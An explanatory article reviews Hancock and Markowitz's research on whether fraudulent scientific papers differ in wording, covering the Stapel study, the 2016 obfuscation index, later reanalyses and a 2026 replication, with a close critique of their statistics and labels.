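# Jeff Hancock and David Markowitz on linguistic traces of scientific fraud

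## The Stapel case and the 2014 study of his papers

Jeff Hancock and David Markowitz are communication researchers who study how people's word choice changes when they lie. In 2014 and 2016 they published two studies of whether scientists write differently when their data are fake. The 2014 study compared fraudulent and genuine papers by the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel. The 2016 study compared 253 papers that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn, for data fraud with similar papers that had not been retracted. Data fraud means fabricating, falsifying or manipulating research data, and excludes plagiarism, authorship disputes and honest error. Both men worked at Cornell University at the time of the first study. By the second they were at Stanford, Hancock as a professor of communication and Markowitz as a graduate student, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers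 uncover patterns in how scientists lie about their data*. Hancock also drew attention in 2024, when a court declaration he had submitted turned out to cite works that do not exist.

### Lying and word choice

In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, Markowitz and Hancock (2014) drew on several older explanations of why lying might affect wording. Anxious liars may express more negative emotion, defensive liars may use more negations, and liars trying to persuade may exaggerate. Keeping an invented story consistent takes effort, so liars may use simpler sentences with fewer conjunctions. Reality monitoring theory holds that accounts of invented events contain less concrete detail than accounts of real ones, because people describing real events can draw on remembered sights and sounds.

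Hancock's earlier work suggested that liars misjudge how often a kind of word belongs in a given kind of text. He co-wrote a 2011 study that found too few spatial details and too many superlatives in fake hotel reviews, and a 2012 study that found dishonest online daters misjudged how often to describe themselves positively in their profiles.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that these cues depend heavily on context, including the type of lie and how the liar produces the message. A journal article is a fairly unpromising place to look for them. Its authors plan and revise it and pass it through co-authors and editors, and the genre's conventions almost rule out "I" and "my", whose frequency is among the cues researchers observe most often.

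### The Stapel affair

Stapel worked at the University of Amsterdam in the 1990s, became a professor at Groningen in 2000 and later moved to Tilburg. In late August 2011, three young researchers in his Tilburg department, who had been watching him for months, told the head of department that they suspected him of falsifying data. Tilburg suspended him in early September and dismissed him soon afterwards. Each of the three universities then appointed a committee, and together the committees examined everything he had published since 1994. In their joint final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012, published in English as *Flawed Science*), the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees wrote that they knew of no earlier case in which investigators had examined a fraudster's entire output.

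*Tools of the data detective*, a 2025 review of statistical methods for spotting fabrication, mentions duplicated rows in Stapel's data sets as one of the things the young researchers noticed. Wording played no part in how they caught him. The committees found more duplication, including a 2008 paper in which 15 of the 32 cells in a results table repeated a mean and standard deviation. Other papers reported very large effects on questionnaire scales whose items barely correlated with one another, which is close to impossible with real answers. Stapel himself said that many of the experiments he had supposedly run in schools never took place.

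The committees established fraud in 55 publications. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) adds 11 older publications, the first from 1996, in which the committees found indications of fraud but could not prove it. Levelt (2013) and his two fellow committee chairs gave a slightly different count in a letter to *The Psychologist*, with 55 of 137 publications fraudulent and another 10 showing serious evidence of fraud. None of the co-authors had taken part in the fraud. By the time Markowitz and Hancock's study came out, journals had retracted 54 of the papers, according to the blog Retraction Watch.

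### How the study compared the papers

The Stapel case was unusually useful for studying the language of fraud. Most studies of lying have to stage the lies or guess which statements are lies. Here, investigators had already sorted dozens of Stapel's papers into fraudulent and genuine ones, so the two groups could be compared within one person's writing.

Stapel had not written all of them himself. He often gave fabricated data to students and colleagues, who found results in the data and wrote them up in good faith. Markowitz and Hancock therefore kept only the papers on which he was first author, and they also dropped those not in English. That left 24 fraudulent papers with 170,008 words and 25 genuine papers with 189,705 words. They pasted the main text of each group, from introduction through discussion, into its own file, forming what linguists call a corpus.

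They then ran both corpora through Wmatrix, a program that labels each word by part of speech and by field of meaning. It works out the part of speech from the sentence, so "store" can be labeled as a noun (a shop) or a verb (to keep something). The fields of meaning come from a scheme with 21 broad fields, such as psychological states or science and technology. Wmatrix gets about 96 to 97% of the part-of-speech labels and 92% of the meaning labels right. Errors in the meaning labels do little harm as long as they are equally common in both corpora.

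To compare the corpora, Wmatrix computes a log-likelihood ratio for each category of words. This statistic measures how far a category's frequency differs between two corpora, given their sizes. Take the category "means and methods", with words like "pattern" and "procedure". It turned up 822 times in the fraudulent corpus and 576 times in the genuine one, or 1,398 times altogether. The fraudulent corpus holds 47.3% of all the words, so if fraud made no difference it should hold 47.3% of these words too, which is about 661. The genuine corpus should hold the other 737. The ratio multiplies each observed count by the natural logarithm of observed over expected, adds the results and doubles the sum:

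2 × [822 × ln(822 / 660.7) + 576 × ln(576 / 737.3)] = 2 × (179.6 − 142.2) ≈ 74.7

A category that occurs at the same rate in both corpora scores zero. A score above 10.83 means a p value below .001, so chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Markowitz and Hancock chose this strict cut-off because they were making many comparisons.

### What they found

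Markowitz and Hancock reported 13 categories, eight related to scientific writing and five that earlier research had linked to deception. Seven passed the cut-off. The table converts their counts to rates per 10,000 words.

| Category | Examples | Fraudulent | Genuine | Log-likelihood ratio | p < .001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means and methods | pattern, procedure | 48 | 30 | 74.68 | yes |
| Certainty | explicit, precise | 49 | 34 | 51.13 | yes |
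| Investigation | feedback, assess | 78 | 67 | 16.38 | yes |
| Amplifiers | more, extreme | 70 | 59 | 16.24 | yes |
| Diminishers | less, somewhat | 12 | 16 | 13.21 | yes |
| Reasoning | interpret, comprehend | 46 | 39 | 10.52 | no |
| Quantities | multiple, enough | 41 | 44 | 1.73 | no |
| Cause and effect | determine, result | 262 | 269 | 1.67 | no |
| Emotional states | affective, mood | 15 | 7 | 54.22 | yes |
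| Adjectives | cooperative, difficult | 973 | 1,018 | 18.65 | yes |
| Negations | no, not | 80 | 85 | 2.99 | no |
| Conjunctions | and, or | 326 | 318 | 1.80 | no |
| Discrepancies | could, should | 107 | 108 | 0.21 | no |

Markowitz and Hancock thought Stapel was overdoing it in the fake papers. He used more words about methods and investigation, more amplifiers to talk up his results, and fewer words that would have toned them down. They argued that the lower rate of adjectives fitted reality monitoring, since Stapel had mostly invented his data outright and so had no real sessions with participants to describe.

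The cues from deception research did less well. Negations, conjunctions and discrepancy terms (words like "could" and "should") showed no difference. Emotion words did, but they were words like "mood" and "affect", which described what the participants supposedly felt, and none were related to anxiety. Markowitz and Hancock suggested that the cues may have failed because scientific prose is formal, scientists have time to revise it, and Stapel had long practice at lying. They also noted that fraudulent corporate reports tend to be more complex than honest ones, although the theory that lying takes effort predicts simpler text. They followed up on that observation in their 2016 study with an "obfuscation index", a score for hard-to-assess writing.

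Apart from the differences in wording, the fraudulent papers had fewer authors, averaging 2.00 against 2.28 for the genuine papers. The difference was only just significant at the conventional .05 threshold (p = .048). Markowitz and Hancock connected it with research suggesting that small groups are easier to deceive than large ones. The numbers of experiments and references per paper did not differ.

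### Sorting the papers by their wording

Two groups of papers can differ on average even when individual papers are hard to classify, so Markowitz and Hancock fitted a statistical model that used the 13 categories to classify each paper as fraudulent or genuine. A model tends to classify the papers it was fitted to more accurately than new ones, because the fit partly reflects those papers' quirks. Cross-validation guards against this by testing the model only on papers left out of the fitting. In the "leave-one-out" version, the researchers fit the model to 48 papers, use it to classify the 49th, and repeat this until each paper has been left out once.

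| | Classified as fraudulent | Classified as genuine | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent papers (24) | 17 | 7 | 70.8% |
| Genuine papers (25) | 7 | 18 | 72.0% |

Overall the model got 35 of 49 right, or 71.4%. Calling every paper genuine would have scored 51%.

So a paper's wording gave some indication of whether it was fraudulent, but not enough to accuse anybody. Markowitz and Hancock wrote that using the method as a forensic tool, though "tempting", "does not seem feasible, at least for now". The model wrongly marked 28% of the genuine papers as fraudulent and missed 29% of the fraudulent ones. It was also based on a single author's papers, and Markowitz and Hancock did not know whether it would work on anyone else's.

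Press coverage made bolder claims than the paper did. Motherboard opened by suggesting that flowery language may be the best way to tell whether a study is bogus, although the paper found fewer adjectives in the fakes. It also advised readers to look further into any study that sounds a little too confident or uses a lot of methodological jargon. Pacific Standard's headline, *Linguistic Analysis Reveals Research Fraud*, claims much more than 71% accuracy supports. Further down, both articles did mention the caution about relying on one author's writing.

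### Problems with the numbers and the labels

Pacific Standard also repeated the study's figure that Stapel used "nearly 3,000 fewer adjectives" in his fake papers. The subtraction is correct (19,314 minus 16,535 is 2,779), but the genuine corpus is almost 20,000 words longer. At the genuine papers' rate, the fraudulent corpus would have contained about 17,310 adjectives, so the real shortfall is around 770. That is about 32 adjectives in each of 24 papers averaging about 7,000 words, too few for a reader to notice. Markowitz and Hancock also compared raw counts when they wrote that Stapel used nearly a third more certainty terms in the fake papers, which understated the difference of about 45% per word.

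A worse problem with the certainty result is its name. According to a note under the study's table, Markowitz and Hancock renamed some Wmatrix categories for clarity, and "certainty" is their name for the category Wmatrix calls "Detailed". Under the original label, the fraudulent papers score higher on detail, yet Markowitz and Hancock argue from the adjectives that these papers contained less of it. One can reconcile the two by reading "precise" and "explicit" as claims to precision rather than descriptions, but that is an interpretation, and readers who see only "certainty" will not know that they need one. The words usually quoted in support don't belong in the category either. Markowitz and Hancock gave "profoundly", "extremely" and "considerably" as examples right after their sentence on certainty, and both magazines repeated the list, but "profoundly" appears under amplifiers in the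 study's table.

Some of these words may reflect what the papers were about. "Explicit" is a technical term in social psychology, where researchers contrast explicit with implicit judgments, and a 2004 Stapel paper, later retracted, has "explicit versus implicit social comparisons" in its title. The surplus of "certainty" words in the fraudulent corpus is only about 260, and a few papers on that topic could account for a good part of it. The adjectives may also reflect subject matter. The study's examples include "dominant", "agreeable" and "cooperative", which are names of personality traits and very common in experiments on how people judge one another. "More" and "less", which the study lists as an amplifier and a diminisher, are the ordinary way to report which group scored higher.

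Markowitz and Hancock considered whether topic explained the difference in emotion words. They found no significant difference in emotion terms in the abstracts and keywords, and concluded that topic was not responsible. This check is weak because abstracts and keywords are short, so a real difference in topic could easily fail to reach significance in them. The surplus of emotion words is also only about 137 words in the whole fraudulent corpus, which one long paper about mood could supply.

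That example also shows the problem with pooling the papers. The log-likelihood ratio treats each of the 359,713 words as an independent observation, but an author who uses "mood" once in a paper will probably use it fifty times, and those fifty uses are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. The effective sample size is nearer to 49 papers than to 360,000 words, so the p values in the table are too small, by an amount that can't be calculated from pooled counts. The largest differences might well remain significant in a test that compared papers rather than words, but the difference in diminishers, at 13.21 against a cut-off of 10.83, looks much less secure.

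The classifier does treat each paper as a single unit, which makes it better evidence than the table of word counts. But the model had 13 predictors and only 49 papers, with fewer than two fraudulent papers for each predictor, so it will fit accidents in the data along with any real pattern. Leave-one-out testing reveals much of this overfitting, so the 71.4% accuracy is more informative than the significance test Markowitz and Hancock reported for the model's fit. Even so, 35 correct out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 58% and 82%.

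Readers made some of these points in the comments under Retraction Watch's article on the study. One, a self-described data scientist working on text mining, said the test was easy because it used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine papers, whereas real submissions would be wildly unbalanced and come from other fields. Another dismissed the findings as "data-dependent cherry picking". That is harsher than the published record supports, since Markowitz and Hancock reported six categories that missed their cut-off. But Wmatrix offers many more categories than the 13 they used, and if they chose those after looking at the results, cross-validation would not correct for it, because the held-out papers would already have influenced the choice. A commenter also recalled that Stapel, in his autobiography, described hating inventing data and rushing through it. Perhaps he rushed the writing as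 well, in which case the style would reflect haste. A psychologist in the same thread disagreed, arguing that a man so keen on fame would have taken care over his manuscripts whether or not the data were real. Nobody in the thread tested any of these ideas.

A larger problem is that, by Markowitz and Hancock's own count, the two groups of papers also differed in their number of authors. They had called their results impressive because fraud was "the only difference between the two corpora". If the fraudulent papers had fewer co-authors, Stapel probably wrote a larger share of their prose, and some of the difference in style could come from how much of the writing was his.

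The genuine and fraudulent papers probably differ in date too. Univers' *Levelt* (2012), an article in Tilburg University's newspaper, gives 2004 as the year of the first publication in which the investigators could confirm fraud. The Tilburg committee found fraud in all ten publications on its list from 2007 to 2011 with Stapel as first author, though two of these were theoretical chapters that it counted as fraudulent because they relied on fraudulent articles. A few late genuine papers may appear on the Groningen committee's list, which included articles from dissertations defended there. But most of the 25 genuine papers must be early work, and the 24 fraudulent ones late work. Over fifteen years, a Dutch academic's English and topics change, as does what journals expect in a methods section. Any of these changes could shift the rates in the table even if no data were faked. The 2014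 study did not match the papers by year, which would have helped separate the effects of these changes from those of fraud.

Markowitz and Hancock wrote that the committees had established 70 publications as genuine. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees made a weaker claim, describing these as publications in which fraud could not be established. The Tilburg committee had data for 38 of the 46 experimental articles it judged, and the Groningen committee for 29 of 45. The Amsterdam committee, which dealt with the 32 publications from 1994 to 1999, had no original data and had to look for statistically improbable results in the printed articles. Stapel said that, as far as he could remember, he had not committed fraud in those years. Even where nobody suspected invention, the work was often poor. The three chairs wrote in their letter that malpractice short of fraud appeared in a majority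 of the publications Stapel co-authored.

The fraudulent label is also imprecise, since the Tilburg and Groningen committees applied it to any empirical paper with at least one faked study, even if the other studies were honest. Errors in the labels were probably not random. The committees could prove fraud most easily where data survived, and data survived mostly for recent papers, so an early fake was more likely to be labeled genuine. If the errors had been random, they would have reduced the difference between the groups, and the true effect of fraud on Stapel's writing would be larger than the one in the table.

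## The 2016 study of obfuscation in retracted papers

Markowitz and Hancock's next study, *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (2016), moved from one fraudster to 253 fraudulent papers by many authors. Only one was Stapel's, and Markowitz described most of the rest as "one-off deceptions" in Retraction Watch's *Can linguistic patterns identify data cheats?*. The study tested a single prediction from research on company reports, that people with something to hide make their writing harder to check, rather than trying a long list of deception cues.

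### The hypothesis from financial reporting

Investors have limited time, and share prices may not fully reflect facts that are hard to find in a report, so managers with bad news have a reason to hide it in long sentences and technical vocabulary. The accounting researcher Feng Li (2006) tested this idea on 55,719 annual reports in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, a draft of a 2008 article that Markowitz and Hancock relied on. Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports that were harder to read, but the effect was tiny. Reports at the 75th percentile of earnings required about 0.05 fewer years of schooling to read than those at the 25th. Li also found no sign that difficult prose fooled the stock market, and called the benefit to managers a puzzle.

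Markowitz and Hancock took five signs of obfuscation from this literature: lower readability, more jargon, more abstract wording, more causal terms and fewer positive emotion terms. They included causal terms because people covering something up may explain more. Stanford News explained that a fraudulent author may avoid praising the data for fear of inviting questions. This explanation fits poorly with the 2014 study, in which Stapel's praise of his own results was supposedly a sign of his fraud.

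The financial evidence also doesn't fit the list neatly. Li's companies had poor earnings, which is not fraud, and their use of causal and positive emotion words was not significantly related to current earnings, though it was related to how long profits lasted. Humpherys, Moffitt and colleagues (2011) did study fraud. In *Identification of fraudulent financial statements using linguistic credibility analysis*, they examined 202 financial disclosures and found more imagery and more pleasant language in the fraudulent ones, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the list.

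Bad news may also be harder to explain, with no intent to hide anything. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (2017) offers evidence against that explanation, at least for companies. The firms most likely to have massaged their earnings to beat the previous year's figure wrote more complex reports, even though they had good news to announce. Scientists are in a different position because they have to get their papers past reviewers, who may reject what they can't understand, whereas a company has to file its report whether or not anyone can follow it.

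### Choosing the papers

Markowitz and Hancock searched PubMed, an archive of mostly biomedical research, for papers retracted for misconduct from 1973 through 2013. Two coders read each retraction notice and decided whether the reason was data fraud. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both coders labeled about four-fifths of the papers as fraud, the same share as in the final labels, they disagreed on roughly one notice in nine. Markowitz and Hancock settled the disagreements using other sources where they could find any. This left 253 papers retracted for fraud and 62 retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations or authorship disputes.

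For each fraudulent paper they picked an unretracted control from the same journal, with the same year and matching keywords where possible. In 48 cases they had to use an adjacent year, and in 24 they found no keyword match and took a paper at random. This was a big improvement on the Stapel comparison, which didn't match papers by year. The fraudulent papers and the controls also had similar numbers of authors and were similar in length, at about 4,000 words on average.

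Some of the control papers could contain undetected fraud. Markowitz and Hancock thought this unlikely because journals retract only about .007% of papers for fraud, but that figure excludes fraud that was never caught. Undetected fraud among the controls would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference the study found.

### How the index works

Most of the measurements came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and reports the percentage of words in each category. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues report in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* that the dictionary contains almost 4,500 words and word stems. The program ignores context, so it counts "support", one of the study's examples of a positive emotion term, as positive emotion even in "these data support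 our hypothesis".

The obfuscation index adds three scores and subtracts two:

obfuscation = causal terms + abstraction + jargon − positive emotion terms − readability

The scores are standardized, meaning that they give a paper's distance from the average in standard deviations.

Markowitz and Hancock measured jargon as the percentage of words missing from the LIWC dictionary. Pennebaker and colleagues ran LIWC on 113 articles from the journal *Science* and found that its dictionary covered only 53.66% of the words. By this measure, about 46% of a typical *Science* article is jargon, including any ordinary words the dictionary lacks.

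Abstraction is the sum of the standardized rates of articles ("a", "the"), prepositions and quantifiers ("more", "few"), with the sign reversed. The measure comes from *Peer to Peer Lending* (2011), in which Larrimore, Jiang, Markowitz and colleagues studied online loan requests. They treated these words as signs of concrete description, which they expected to win lenders' trust. The measure may be less suited to biomedical prose. For example, "liver receptor expression" scores as more abstract than "expression of the receptor in the liver", which means the same thing but contains two articles and two prepositions.

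Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. A text that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, close to the average of 24 that Li found for annual reports.

A hypothetical paper with standardized rates of −0.3 for articles, −0.4 for prepositions and −0.1 for quantifiers would have an abstraction score of +0.8.

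| Part (invented scores) | Score | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|
| Causal terms | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Abstraction | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Jargon | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Positive emotion terms | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Readability | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Obfuscation index | | 2.6 |

A second hypothetical paper, average in everything except a readability score of −2.6, would also get 2.6, though the two papers would read quite differently.

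### Results

The fraudulent papers averaged 1.17 on the index and the controls −0.46, a statistically significant difference (F(1, 504) = 24.51, p < .001). The F value implies a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time. All five parts of the index differed in the predicted direction. The last column of the table converts each F value in the same way.

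| Part | Fraudulent papers had | F(1, 504) | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | more | 14.92 | < .001 | 0.34 |
| Jargon | more | 11.37 | < .001 | 0.30 |
| Positive emotion terms | fewer | 8.13 | .005 | 0.25 |
| Causal terms | more | 5.36 | .021 | 0.21 |
| Readability | less | 5.26 | .022 | 0.20 |

The five parts overlap, so five out of five is weaker support than it sounds. Jargon and abstraction correlate at .70, partly because of how the study defines them. Articles, prepositions and quantifiers are all in the LIWC dictionary, which covered 54 percent of the words in the *Science* sample, and they made up about 22 of those 54 percentage points. An author who uses fewer of them gets a higher abstraction score and, unless other dictionary words fill the gap, a higher jargon score too.

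Abstraction probably also counts double in the index. The five differences in the table add up to 1.3 standard deviations, but the average index scores differ by 1.63. The numbers fit much better if abstraction was added to the index as a plain sum of three standardized scores, which would vary about twice as much as any other part. Abstraction and jargon together would then account for around two-thirds of the variation in the index.

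Readability is almost unrelated to the other four parts of the index, with correlations between −.03 and −.10. If fraudsters had a general habit of making their papers hard to follow, long sentences and long words should appear together with jargon and abstraction. They mostly don't, so the index looks more like a sum of separate features than a measure of one thing. Readability was also the part whose result reversed in Markowitz's 2026 replication.

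To check whether retracted papers in general are more obfuscated, Markowitz and Hancock compared the fraudulent papers with the 62 retracted for other reasons. Those 62 had an average obfuscation score of −0.86, slightly below the controls, so retraction alone doesn't explain the result. But the study doesn't describe matching the fraudulent papers with the other retracted papers by journal, year or topic. Ethics violations may well be more common in research on patients, which probably uses fewer technical terms than laboratory work on molecules.

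Markowitz and Hancock also applied the index to the 49 Stapel papers. The fraudulent ones averaged 0.21 and the genuine ones −0.21, with standard errors of about 0.65, so the difference was far from significant. They described this result as supporting the hypothesis and attributed the lack of significance to the small sample. Science News' *Analysis gives a glimpse of the extraordinary language of lying* reported that Stapel's retracted papers "didn't fit the pattern". Neither description is quite right, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to +2.3, which includes both zero and the difference of 1.63 found in the larger study.

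The five features did a poor job of classifying individual papers. In leave-one-out testing, a model using them got 57.2% right, where guessing would get 50%. It correctly flagged 153 of the 253 fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 117 of the 253 controls, a false-positive rate of 46%. A better model built on the same index would not have helped much, because the two groups' scores were only 0.44 standard deviations apart, and at that distance even the best cut-off classifies only about 59% of cases correctly. Markowitz and Hancock wrote that the model was "not feasible for detecting fraudulent science", and compared its accuracy to that of people trying to spot lies.

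### Field and country

Some of the difference might come from the kind of science or the authors' command of English. Markowitz and Hancock tested both possibilities by checking whether the gap between fraudulent and control papers varied across fields or continents, and found no significant variation in either case. The result for fields is weak evidence, because 210 of the 253 pairs were in biology and medicine and only four were in the social sciences. Matching the papers by journal controls better for the kind of science, but still imperfectly, since one cancer journal may publish both molecular studies and clinical trials.

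Continent is a more serious problem because Markowitz and Hancock did not match papers on it. First authors at Asian institutions wrote 79 of the fraudulent papers but only 42 of the controls, while for Europe the counts were 61 and 83. The imbalance across all continents is too large to attribute to chance (a chi-square test on the published counts gives p < .001). Markowitz and Hancock concluded that location was "not a factor" because the gap in obfuscation between fraudulent and genuine papers did not differ detectably between continents, but that is the wrong test for this problem. Suppose papers from Asia score 3 points higher than others whether or not their data are fake. The gap would then be identical on every continent, and the test would show no difference. The fraudulent group would still have a higher average because it contains more papers from Asia.

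In that example, the imbalance would add about 0.44 points to the difference, roughly a quarter of the 1.63. For the imbalance to produce the whole difference, papers from Asia would have to score about 11 points higher, or three standard deviations, which is hard to believe. So the imbalance may have inflated the result but is very unlikely to account for all of it. Some inflation is plausible because Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no articles, and leaving out "a" and "the" raises the abstraction score. Markowitz and Hancock had the data to compare fraudulent and genuine papers within each continent and average the results, but they reported only the test for differences between continents.

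### Did the fraudsters do it on purpose?

Markowitz and Hancock called obfuscation "a strategic and purposeful tactic", and cited the papers' reference lists as evidence. Fraudulent papers had more references than controls on average (42.5 against 38.9), and papers with higher index scores tended to have more references (r = .31). Markowitz told Retraction Watch that each reference gives readers more to evaluate, because they have to consider what the source claims and how it fits the argument.

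But references also make a paper easier to check, and honest authors in technical fields may both cite more and use more specialized words. The correlation could partly result from how the words were counted. Markowitz and Hancock removed brackets and parentheses from the texts before counting, and if they kept the contents, the surnames in citations like "(Smith, 2004)" would mostly have counted as jargon. Markowitz's later replication found fewer references in fraudulent papers.

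Fraudulent papers scored higher on obfuscation in every section, and the size of the gap did not differ significantly between sections. This pattern doesn't establish whether the obfuscation was intentional. An author trying to hide fake data might be expected to concentrate on obscuring the methods and results. A gap that is just as wide in the introduction could equally come from a general difference in style between the two groups of authors.

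Markowitz gave Science News another explanation: "It's difficult for liars to relay information that isn't real." This is close to reality monitoring, and it would make vague writing a side effect of the fraud rather than a deliberate tactic. Word counts can't distinguish between the two, because both would produce the same vague prose.

### The publicity and Hancock's caution

Stanford News announced in 2015 that the pair had "cracked the writing patterns" of scientists who pass along falsified data. Hancock was much more cautious in the same article, saying that automatic tools might be useful but that "much more research is needed before considering this kind of approach". He cited the very high error rate and worried that a fraud detector in the publication process might undermine the trust that science depends on. Quartz's *Scientists commit fraud more often than you think* quoted his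 remark about the error rate but not the one about trust, and reported that the pair hoped to turn the index into a software tool.

Nick Steneck, a historian of science who specializes in research integrity, told Science News that the analysis could help alert editors to papers needing a closer look, but that plenty of honest papers are badly written. A Retraction Watch commenter who had recently published two papers on the same topic, one concrete with few references and the other abstract with many, expected the index to flag the second.

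Stanford University's *Testing for Linguistic Obfuscation*, a web page on techniques for detecting fraud, overstates the difference in jargon. It says that papers retracted for misconduct use "1.5 times more jargon", but the Stanford News article it cites says that fraudulent papers contained "approximately 1.5 percent more jargon", and quotes Markowitz as saying that this came to about 60 extra words per paper. Sixty words is 1.5% of all the words in a 4,000-word paper, so the difference is 1.5 percentage points. If the papers had as much jargon as the *Science* articles in the LIWC sample, a control paper would contain about 1,840 jargon words, and 60 more would be an increase of about 3%. "1.5 times more jargon" would mean at least 900 extra words per paper.

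## Later tests and the limits of detecting fraud from wording

The 2016 model classified only 57.2% of papers correctly. Either fraudulent papers are worded much like other papers, or the five obfuscation features were poor at detecting the differences. Braud and Søgaard (2017) reanalyzed the same 506 papers in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?* and showed that the features were at least part of the problem.

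### Counting every word

Their simplest model counted how often each word occurred and learned from the labeled papers which words pointed to fraud. It was right 71.7% of the time. Their best model added two- and three-word phrases and small fragments of sentence structure, and reached 76.0% accuracy. Features chosen for their meaning did much worse. Hedging words alone gave 54.1% accuracy, and pronouns alone gave 52.2%.

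Braud and Søgaard also argued that leave-one-out testing slightly overstates accuracy. Models like theirs have adjustable settings, and if researchers choose the settings that score best on the held-out papers, those papers are no longer a fair test. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings in a separate round of testing. It lowered the single-word result only from 72.1% to 71.7%. They thought the 57.2% was probably a little high too, though a five-feature model with no settings to adjust would not have this problem.

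Their own figures may be inflated in another way. They describe a procedure, run on all 506 papers, that cut the vocabulary from 65,798 words to 118. The paper doesn't make clear whether the classifiers used only those 118 words. If they did, the test papers had already helped to choose the words.

Many of the words most strongly associated with fraud were technical terms, and Braud and Søgaard suspected that this was a result of overfitting. If one laboratory had several papers retracted, for example, the names of the molecules it studied would help identify fraud in this collection but not in others.

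They found no significant link between fraud and causal terms, one of the five parts of the obfuscation index. They used a different word list from the 2016 study, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the 2016 difference was small and may depend on which words count as causal. The clearest difference they found was that fraudulent papers made fewer comparisons. Most of the other differences they discuss, such as a preference for "therefore" over "since", would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of features they tested.

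### Two mixed follow-ups

*Use of positive terms and certainty language in retracted and non-retracted articles* (Dehdarirad and Schirone, 2026; first published online in 2023) compared 331 biochemistry papers retracted for misconduct with 331 matched papers. The retracted papers were 16% less likely to use positive terms, in line with the 2016 study. They were also 15% less likely to use certainty language when presenting findings, whereas Stapel's fake papers scored higher on "certainty". These results may not conflict, because the "certainty" category in the Stapel study was Wmatrix's "Detailed" category renamed, and because misconduct includes more than data fraud.

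The other follow-up is Zubaly's bachelor's thesis, *The Psychology of Scientific Fraud* (2024). Zubaly pointed out that when a fraudulent paper has several authors, nobody knows whether the fraudster wrote the text. He therefore collected all 22 eligible single-author papers retracted for data fraud in the Retraction Watch database. He also added 22 fraudulent papers with several authors and 44 genuine papers, matched where possible on topic, year, country, institutional prestige and the first author's gender. He preregistered the study, publishing his plan before collecting the data.

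The fraudulent papers scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the obfuscation index, but the difference was not significant (p = .13). The thesis's sample is too small to refute the 2016 finding. Zubaly calculated that a study of this size had only a 31.7% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he observed. Even if the true difference were the 0.44 found in 2016, a study of 88 papers would find a significant result only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original.

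The thesis also gives more reason to doubt that the index measures one thing. Of the ten correlations between the index's five parts, only two were significant in the expected direction, and two were significant in the opposite direction. Zubaly noted that the sample was so small that chance could explain this. But readability was already nearly unrelated to the other parts in the 2016 data. Zubaly also describes an unpublished 2022 thesis by Schmidt that found no difference in readability between 314 retracted papers and matched controls.

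### The 2026 replication

In *Retractions Revisited* (October 2026), Markowitz repeated the 2016 study without Hancock, using a sample a little over three times as large. He compared 800 fraudulent papers published between 2013 and 2025 with 800 controls. Each control came from the same journal and year as the fraudulent paper it was paired with, and 98% of the pairs also matched on topic.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, sorted 16,663 retraction notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear, and a third model settled the 297 disagreements. This identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. The 800 pairs are those for which Markowitz could obtain both full texts. The two models agreed more often than the human coders had in 2016, with a kappa of .945 against .64. But both models could misread a vague notice in the same way, and the paper describes no check against human coders.

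The fraudulent papers again scored higher on obfuscation, but by less. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, next to the 2016 figure.

| | 2016 | 2026 | Direction in fraudulent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation index | 0.44 | 0.27 | higher in both |
| Abstraction | 0.34 | 0.28 | higher in both |
| Jargon | 0.30 | 0.23 | higher in both |
| Positive terms | 0.25 | 0.28 | lower in both |
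| Causal terms | 0.21 | 0.16 | higher in both |
| Readability | 0.20 | 0.35 | lower in 2016, higher in 2026 |

With an effect size of 0.27, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 58% of the time. Four of the index's five parts replicated, which is good evidence that those differences were not due to chance in the first sample. The fifth, readability, showed the largest difference, but the fraudulent papers were easier to read, the opposite of what was predicted. Easier reading lowers a paper's score on the index, so this reduced the overall difference. The published correlations imply that the other four parts alone would have given an effect size of about 0.39.

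They also suggest that abstraction again had extra weight, as it probably did in 2016. With equal weights for all five parts, the difference would be about 0.24.

Readability is the part of the index closest to the original hypothesis about company reports. Markowitz suggested that the reversal might come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell them to researchers. Their prose may be formulaic and easy to read but short on detail. He called this speculative. If paper mills were the cause, the gap might have widened as they grew, but he reported that his results were largely consistent over time.

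The difference in reference counts, which Markowitz and Hancock had cited in 2016 as evidence of a deliberate tactic, also reversed. In the new sample, fraudulent papers had slightly fewer references than genuine ones (p = .023). Zubaly had found no significant difference.

### Missing adjectives

Markowitz then examined why fraudulent papers score higher on obfuscation, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups arises through a third variable. He tested three variables: the number of references, a measure of psychological distancing (liars avoiding words like "I" and "we", for example), and the rate of adjectives. He used adjectives as a proxy for reality monitoring, the theory that people describe invented events in less detail.

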